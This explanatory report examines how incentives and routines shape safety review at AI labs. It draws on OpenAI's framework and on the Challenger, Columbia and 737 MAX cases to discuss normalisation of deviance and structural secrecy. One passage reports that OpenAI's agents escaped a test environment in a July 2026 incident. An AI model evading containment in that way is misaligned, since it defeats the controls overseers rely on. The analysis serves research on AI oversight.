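# How organisational routines and incentives shape safety review and capability requirements at AI labs

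## How AI labs review a model and set capability requirements

Safety review at an AI lab is the series of tests, judgements and sign-offs that a model must pass before the lab trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. The labs here are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each lab runs most of its own review under a rulebook it wrote, usually called a safety framework. Twelve companies had published one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them.

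The company that reviews a model also wants to sell it, so the result of the review depends partly on how the company works, including its routines and incentives. In the study of organisations, a routine is a repeated, shared way of doing a task that people follow without deciding afresh each time, such as running the same tests before every launch. An incentive is anything that makes a choice more or less rewarding for the person or company making it.

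### Capability targets and capability thresholds

Labs set two kinds of capability requirement. A capability target is a level of performance that a lab aims to reach, often by a set date. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the lab's own rules require a halt or stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted access.

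OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. At that point OpenAI must have stricter security in place.

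Suppose a lab's management also makes that same level of ability a target, and tells a team to build an assistant that good by next autumn. Reaching it earns the team praise but also gives the lab new duties. A single test result can therefore be good news for the people who built the model and extra work for the people who have to launch it.

### From training to release

OpenAI's written procedure describes the steps in the most detail. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and in-house agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers minor updates if the model's abilities jump unexpectedly. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides whether the procedure applies.

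The 2025 procedure concentrates on the period just before release, but during 2026 OpenAI began to check earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold at that time. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such frontier run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, and in September it was still drafting the rules.

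By November OpenAI was dividing a model's life into three stages, set out in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research the lab keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. During internal deployment staff use the model while the lab tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors what it does. External deployment comes last. A model can do damage during internal deployment, before it has any customers. Employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages and code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

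OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities in two layers. Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, along with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would also look for ways around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a second layer of "deep dive" work, which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, or tests by a third-party evaluator, who usually works with access the lab grants voluntarily.

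No single score settles the matter. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, and this discretion allows it to be cautious or to do what is convenient. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also mentions counting a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out. OpenAI describes this there as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution", but does not promise to do it every time.

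OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High capability level, and during development as well for a model at Critical. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at Critical, it must halt further development. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measure meant to prevent each one, the evidence that the measure works, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place (residual risk). They treat malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems because a filter that stops an attacker does little about a model that acts on its own.

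The Safety Advisory Group reads this report and again has three options. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose additional ones or different release conditions. The framework commits the group to trying to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for a company with products to ship, but it also means that reviewers must consider disruption themselves, before anyone from the product side raises it.

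The last step is the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the lab publishes with the model. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact details where it thinks secrecy or safety requires it. European rules also require a model report. OpenAI says it will consider updating this report every six months for its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

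### Who recommends, who blocks and who overrules

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to launch and decides whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and may reappoint members whose terms have ended. Leadership may also decide without the group, and OpenAI states in an appendix that the group has no power to "filibuster".

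The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI announced that this committee would become an independent oversight body, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. So the formal power to stop a launch rests with the chief executive, who answers for the company's results, and a board that learns much of what it knows from the chief executive's team. Ordinary employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but neither right lets them delay a launch.

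These arrangements may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its whole safety framework after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are harder to describe in the same terms. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. One criterion was whether a company has a senior executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this for describing a similar post in detail. Three other companies, not including Google DeepMind or OpenAI, scored 25%. The researchers could not tell from most of the frameworks who made the final decision or had a veto.

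The scores measure documents as they stood in 2025, and the researchers caution that documented commitments may not match practice. The scores also don't show whether anyone at either lab could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted. A company can describe a risk officer at length without making clear whether that officer has this power, and the absence of such a post at Google DeepMind does not mean that nobody there can block a launch.

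### The incentives around a review

Revenue is the most obvious incentive. A model earns nothing until it is on sale, and safeguards add running costs. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Rival launches add to the pressure because customers can switch to a better model. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

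Investors fund a lab because they expect it to grow, and once its shares trade on an exchange, they can react within hours. An executive considering a delay must then also consider the share price. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that AI's power was growing faster than humans' ability to control it. Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time in premarket trading that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall.

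Employees also have personal incentives to favour launching. Managers deciding on promotions can easily see a launch, but a reviewer who prevented an accident has no visible result to show them. Staff who own shares, including safety staff, gain when a launch goes well and lose when a delay lowers the share price.

Some incentives favour caution. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three commercial reasons for a lab to do safety research: it protects the company's reputation, it helps with regulation, and some of it makes the product more useful. The paper also suggests that companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grow. The legal penalties look modest beside those stakes. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues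 note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

People disagree about whether AI labs put safety or growth first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

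### Five mechanisms

There are at least five ways in which routines and incentives could change the outcome of a review. At this stage they are hypotheses.

1. Deadlines shorten review. When development runs late and the launch date stays where it was, the testers lose the time and the slowest tests are the first to go.
2. The burden of proof moves to those who urge delay. Reviewers who ought to be asking for evidence that a model is safe end up having to prove that it is dangerous.
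3. Warnings do not reach those who decide. A tester's doubt loses a little detail in each summary on its way up, and the executive reads a clean conclusion even though nobody hid anything.
4. Labs rewrite requirements to fit what they can meet. If a rule stands in the way of a launch, editing the rule may be cheaper than satisfying it.
5. Reviewers depend on those they review. Someone who controls a reviewer's pay, access or reappointment can discourage an unwelcome finding without ever asking for a different one.

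### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

The meetings where these mechanisms would operate are private. Outsiders can read the system card but not earlier drafts, and they can't easily tell whether a quick review was efficient or rushed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. When a lab lets assessors see confidential material, it usually does so under a one-off contract and can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish.

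Labs have started to give outside evaluators a little more access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess its models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a lab with access like that of its employees. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

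Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than outsiders usually get, but the four assignments cover only the models, their training and the systems that monitor them. The announced subjects do not include how OpenAI's leadership makes launch decisions.

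The evidence has to come from several sources, each with its own weakness. A lab's rulebook records what it promised, and its testing times record some of what it did. Incident investigators can obtain internal messages, but only after something has gone wrong. Safety staff saw decisions being made, but they have their own stake in the argument and often speak anonymously. Experiments on deadlines or paid reviewers can isolate a cause, though usually in a setting unlike an AI lab, and mathematical models can show what competition would lead to if their assumptions held. The fullest records of a safety decision come from older technologies, where official investigators read the memos after an accident and questioned the people who had signed off.

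## Case studies of safety review in spaceflight, nuclear weapons and aviation

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings failed to seal. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA staff had followed the steps of the agency's elaborate safety review.

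The best-known study of the decision is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted to know why people who knew the seals were burning kept approving flights.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster consisted of steel cases stacked end to end. Two O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them. In a 1977 test with pressurised water, the joint opened slightly, although the designers had calculated that pressure would close it.

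The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later traced how Thiokol and NASA responded to this result. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening mattered and planned no further tests of it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, he called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Investigators found no reply to either memo.

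In 1980 NASA listed the shuttle's booster joint as a part that had a backup but whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In the same entry, NASA warned that nobody knew whether the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres). Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 NASA stopped listing the joint as having a backup, but it kept flying the shuttle with that joint.

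The design did not allow for any erosion, so the first case was a warning. Engineers studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage and recommended flying. When more damage appeared, they again recorded it, reviewed it, officially accepted the risk and flew. They compared each new case with the damage they had already accepted, so the limit could move a long way in small steps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on a later shuttle accident, compares this growing record of tolerated damage to "an elastic waistband".

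The order of the evidence also made it hard to stay alarmed. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that a damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Other incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. In January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three nights of unprecedented cold, hot gas damaged a primary ring and reached the backup. Engineers realised that they needed data on cold weather, but collecting it remained a low priority because such cold was rare in Florida. Once erosion became common, people took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

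NASA's main check was the Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels. At the lowest level, contractors certified their own hardware in writing. At the highest, senior officials held the final review about two weeks before launch. Vaughan describes the process as adversarial and open to all, but the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their engineering analysis. Presentations got shorter at each level, and each level had to reach agreement, so doubts were lost before they reached the top. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure and its dependence on information from others keep the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is.

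In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on further launches because of O-ring damage. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that officials at the top two levels of the review knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. It thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. Vaughan, by contrast, writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and that what matters is how they understood the risk. Both accounts could be partly right, because a senior official could know that seals sometimes eroded without knowing that a manager kept waiving a launch constraint imposed because of that erosion.

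### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, or about −5°C. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). At 8:45 that evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed this on a conference call. Mulloy objected: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was safe to fly, but before Challenger's final launch, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later put it, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They could not quantify the danger because nobody had tested how cold affected O-ring erosion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could only say that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Earlier approvals help explain why the tests had not been done. NASA had classed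 the erosion as an acceptable risk and spent its time and money on problems it considered more serious.

Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately. When they could not get everyone to agree, they voted without the engineers, and the company withdrew its objection. When a NASA official asked whether anyone on the call had anything to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still disagreed later testified that management's authority had intimidated them and that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F (2°C).

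### What normalisation of deviance means

Vaughan calls what happened in the years before the launch normalisation of deviance. People notice a departure from their own standard, examine it and officially accept it, and it then becomes the standard for the next case. Each time nothing terrible happens, the next departure becomes easier to accept. Nobody has to break a rule or believe they are taking a serious risk.

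This differs from the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers know about the danger, weigh it against the benefits and go ahead anyway. Vaughan recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had expected to find just that. The commission's report had made NASA look like a typical case of misconduct. She changed her mind after working through the commission's 160 interviews, her own interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material (a figure from Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). NASA had followed a clear decision procedure, and engineers as well as managers had come to treat erosion as acceptable. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience.

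The commission's own conclusion was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to prevent a predictable accident. The records from the years before the launch mostly support Vaughan's account, because engineers with little to gain from the schedule also kept approving flights. The records from the final night support it less. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, testified that he decided not to take Thiokol's concerns to the next level of management. Structural secrecy does not explain why those concerns went no further, because one manager chose not to pass them on.

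Production pressure, the push to deliver on time and within budget, only partly explains why NASA kept flying despite problems with the O-rings. NASA also had a schedule to keep when it stopped flights, sometimes for months, over faults such as bad wiring that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle. It treated the O-rings differently because engineers had already classed the O-ring problems as a nuisance that the shuttle could tolerate.

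Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, described another process, practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. In practical drift, what people do slowly departs from what the written procedure requires. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that the other units still follow them. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly have to rely on one another. At NASA, by contrast, people mostly followed the written procedure, but their judgement of how much damage was acceptable changed.

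Suppose an AI lab treats a score of 20 on a hacking test as a warning, then launches a new model that scores 23. An outsider who saw only the launch could not tell the following four cases apart. If executives believe the model is dangerous and launch it for the revenue, they are amoral calculators. In practical drift, the testers have been running a shorter test than the rules require, and the launch team assumes they ran the full one. Under production pressure alone, the reviewers want to investigate but run out of time. In normalisation of deviance, the reviewers investigate, write down why 23 is acceptable, and later compare the next model's 26 with 23 instead of 20.

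People often use "normalization of deviance" more loosely. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, relays the security researcher Johann Rehberger's argument that companies increasingly let unreliable AI output trigger important actions because it worked last time. This captures the false comfort of past success, but Willison defines deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, which could also describe a company that knowingly cuts corners.

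### The second shuttle accident

NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way back, killing its crew of seven. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, although only the images could have shown whether the wing was badly damaged.

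All this happened after NASA had reformed its review following Challenger. It had opened every level of the Flight Readiness Review to engineers, started recording anomalies to make trends visible, and created a safety office at headquarters. But the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

Vaughan and the Board both concluded that the same process had caused the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and its report uses her concepts. Vaughan also warns that hindsight after Columbia led people to look for reforms that had failed, and that they tended to miss any mistakes the reforms had prevented.

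### Boeing's 737 MAX and delegated review

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, drawing on a congressional investigation and later books. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and modifying the existing 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modification also spared airlines expensive simulator training. MCAS started as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

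The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, was supposed to check this work, but Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the certification, FAA managers overruled them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing pointed to the system's performance in a military tanker as sufficient proof, although the version in the 737 MAX had important differences.

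The gradual expansion of MCAS looks like normalisation of deviance, but other parts of the case look closer to a deliberate trade of safety for money. Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe Boeing suppressing safety activities. The case is therefore better evidence about reviewers who depend on the firm they review than about the normalisation of deviance Vaughan found at NASA.

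The comparison with AI labs is also imperfect. The FAA had legal authority over the aircraft and handed part of the work to Boeing, whereas AI labs often had no outside authority to delegate the work to them.

### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even well-run organisations will eventually have catastrophic accidents if the parts of their systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and operators with contradictory instrument readings misunderstood what the reactor was doing. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding new interactions.

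Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology well, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises their findings on these high-reliability organisations. Staff study every near miss and treat a long period without incidents as a reason to look harder for problems. They debate several explanations of an event before settling on one. A small group watches operations closely, teams practise dealing with surprises, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

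OpenAI gives its ordinary employees no such power to halt a launch, and the practice would not be simple to copy. Aircraft carrier crews learn what normal looks like by repeating similar operations many times, but a lab launching a new model has much less experience with it.

High-reliability theorists can credit an organisation's clean safety record to skill, while followers of Perrow can say it has just been lucky so far. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tried to test both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline, several layers of backup and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

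Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear on the fence, thinking it was an intruder. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring a radar station there so that commanders would have a second source of information if they lost contact with the station. A crash into the station could have cut off both sources at once and looked like a Soviet attack.

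He concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. Backups had sometimes created new dangers, and the organisations involved had reasons to play down their mistakes instead of learning from them. But there was no accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion, which defenders of high-reliability research can fairly count in their favour. Near-accidents don't show whether skill or luck prevented the failure, and in Wisconsin both seem to have played a part.

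Sagan's point about mistakes also applies outside the military. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that rewarding people for an accident-free record can discourage them from reporting accidents. A lab that praised teams for having no incidents could discourage reporting in the same way.

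### Do AI labs show the same pattern?

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They claim that AI labs show all four at once. Some of their support for this claim is direct evidence, but much of it is analogy.

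The paper claims that labs compete hard, which few people would deny, and that people who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. It cites four works of theory and policy for the second claim, none of which studies release meetings. Three date from 2014 to 2018, before any lab had published a safety framework, and the fourth is about collaboration between labs. OpenAI's written rules put the burden on those seeking release, since staff must present evidence that the safeguards work before a model at the High threshold can go on sale. The paper's sources cannot show whether meetings follow that rule when a deadline is close.

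The paper's evidence for false assurance is research showing that standard tests miss worrying behaviour, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The incident is direct evidence that containment failed, but it does not show that reviewers had relaxed because earlier models had caused no trouble, which the mechanism requires.

Structural secrecy means that a warning loses its force before it reaches the people in charge. As evidence of it at AI labs, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left and publicly complained that products took priority over safety. These first-hand statements do not establish structural secrecy on their own, because leaders may have heard the warnings and chosen the product anyway. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing what the researchers reported with what the executives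 read.

The claim about oversight has the best direct support, because the labs' public frameworks show that they define, run and enforce most of their own tests. The word "erosion" fits less well, because outside oversight of AI labs is so new that there has been little to erode, whereas the FAA once had more independence from Boeing and lost some of it. The paper makes a stronger argument that expertise collects inside the labs, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their work.

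The paper "cannot offer a smoking gun" and acknowledges that resignations and rewritten policies might also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. It is mainly useful for showing researchers what to look for. On structural secrecy, for example, they could check whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group really uses its power to ask for further tests. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge a project team's conclusions, so a reviewer who can get new evidence is better placed than they were.

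### Why a safety culture is hard to install

Safety culture grows out of a workplace's history and who holds power there, which complicates the natural response to these cases of telling labs to build a better one. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a tool or, in a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey, as "an operating system to be installed". Culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object, but whether the objection changes anything depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to take a short-term loss when someone raises a serious concern.

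Vaughan recounts that in December 2003, after the Columbia accident, NASA asked contractors to bid for a project to analyse its culture and remove whatever harmed safety. It gave them three weeks to apply, later extended by ten days, and wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. The winning firm ran a survey, which 40% of staff answered, and planned to train managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Vaughan objected that this did nothing about schedule pressure or the distribution of power. The tight deadlines also repeated the kind of pressure that the accident investigators had just criticised.

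Appointing an official critic can fail in a similar way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigning a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. A critic at an AI lab would need access to the test results, protection from retaliation and some influence over the launch. If the critic lacked these, the lab could present the appointment as proof of careful review while going ahead as before.

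### How far the cases can be trusted

Researchers study Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX because they ended in disaster. The records are unusually good for that reason, but cases selected this way cannot show how often the same behaviour is harmless. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions before Challenger and another 87 before Columbia without losing a vehicle, and many anomalies turned up on every mission. Engineers have to accept some departures from the design or nothing would ever fly. The O-ring and foam cases show how two decisions to accept such departures went wrong.

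Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found signs of normalisation in every industry. This makes it less likely that NASA was an exception. But the review doesn't show how common normalisation is, because it collected studies that already applied the idea.

Warnings that precede an accident look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff judged one flight at a time and thought each decision was sound. Anyone reading an AI lab's messages after an accident would likewise be tempted to pick out the one tester who was right and forget the false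 alarms.

Vaughan was an experienced researcher of misconduct when she read an official report and thought greedy managers at NASA were to blame. She changed her mind after studying the archives. Outsiders know far less about launch decisions at AI labs than she knew about NASA when she made that first guess, so confident claims that a lab's leaders are either reckless or innocently drifting into unsafe practices are mostly premature.

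Researchers also disagree about how far lessons from older industries carry over. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety has to start from scratch, since people, incentives and approval procedures matter whatever the technology. Barkett and colleagues agree about the organisations but see a difference in the technology. An engineer could take an O-ring out of a recovered booster and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's strange behaviour is a warning or just how the model normally works.

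The analogy is weakest where AI labs lack settled standards, because a practice can only be called deviant if people have agreed what is normal. NASA expected no erosion under its design, so investigators could see when the agency started accepting it. AI labs have few standards like this. The analogy does fit where a lab has written down in advance which test result counts as a warning, as OpenAI does with its preset scores. Researchers can then check whether the lab later accepts worse results or changes the rule.

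A lab may change a rule because it has learned that the old one was poor, so a change alone doesn't prove drift. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at the timing. Revisions that follow new safety findings point to learning, while revisions that loosen the rules after a rival's launch point to normalisation. The test is useful but rough, because safety findings and rival launches can arrive in the same month, and a lab that wants a looser rule for commercial reasons can usually find a technical reason to justify it.

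## Case studies of how organisations set performance requirements

Years before the first readiness review, engineers had set a standard for the shuttle booster that allowed no O-ring erosion. Reviewers compare a product with a requirement, so the people who set the requirement influence what reviewers look for and often how long they have. Two of the most detailed studies of how organisations choose requirements concern nuclear weapons.

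### How missile accuracy became a requirement

The first American long-range missiles of the Cold War could miss their targets by kilometres, but by the 1980s the best landed within a few hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that people with different interests pushed for accuracy and, between them, made it a requirement, rather than it being a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

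How accurate a missile needs to be depends on its target. A large warhead that lands a kilometre off will still devastate a city, but one aimed at an enemy missile in a reinforced underground silo has to land close by. Extreme accuracy was therefore worth its cost only once someone wanted to hit silos.

Guidance laboratories wanted to build better instruments. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT specialised in inertial guidance, which works out a missile's position using only onboard instruments, and new missile programmes paid for this work. In the early 1960s the Navy had submarines that the Soviet Union could hardly find, but their missiles were not accurate enough to threaten silos. The Air Force, which was competing with the Navy, could defend its share of the mission and the budget by stressing targets that only its missiles could hit. Some civilian strategists wanted a president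 to have choices other than destroying cities, and their plans assumed accurate missiles. Engineers could therefore justify their work by citing a military need, and officers and strategists could support their own arguments with the accuracy that engineers promised.

Inertial navigation developed differently in airliners. Once it could guide an aircraft across an ocean, airlines cared more about cost and reliability, and manufacturers worked on those instead.

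Accurate missiles also created a new danger, because they could make a first strike on an opponent's forces more attractive. According to MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines*, people who disliked accuracy for this reason often felt unable to oppose it, because they assumed that it was coming anyway and that arms control could not stop it. Their failure to object then helped make greater accuracy possible.

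### Forecasts that engineers build to

MacKenzie describes steady technical trends as self-fulfilling prophecies, which continue partly because engineers expect them to. Supercomputers are his clearest example. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry roughly agreed on how much supercomputer speeds would increase over time, for example by a factor of ten every five years. Designers used these estimates to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete.

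The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had decided the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert told the designer that new chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

The forecast also limited designers' ambition. A faster machine cost more and carried a greater risk of failure, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Designers who aimed too high could expect their managers and financiers to restrain them, so the expected rate served as a standard for what was realistic. The evidence for this account is thin. MacKenzie could not interview Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the Japanese designers, and he inferred from other evidence that they reasoned in the same way.

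His explanation draws on Herbert Simon, who argued that firms settle for results that are good enough. One of Simon's followers, the economist Sidney Winter, explained why a firm can't simply choose the most profitable option. Finding that option takes information, which costs money, and working out how much information to buy takes more information. In practice people follow rules of thumb, watch a few figures, and look for something better only when those figures fall short. Cray Research, for example, set its research and development budget at 15% of revenue.

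If AI labs work this way, they could set a capability target by following a rule such as "keep up with the expected trend", without anyone asking whether the capability is worth having by that date.

### Why nuclear planners left out fire

For decades, American war planners carefully calculated the blast damage that nuclear weapons would do to buildings but left out the fire damage. The sociologist Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), traces this to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which predates nuclear weapons. Officers who planned to hit a particular factory needed to know how much blast would knock it down, so they paid for research that produced very good predictions of blast.

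A letter to Physics Today supporting Eden describes a recent review of the official American reports on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The survey teams' instructions were evidently to measure blast damage, and they complained several times that fire damage got in the way. They still documented the fires in detail, but planners had no routine for using that information.

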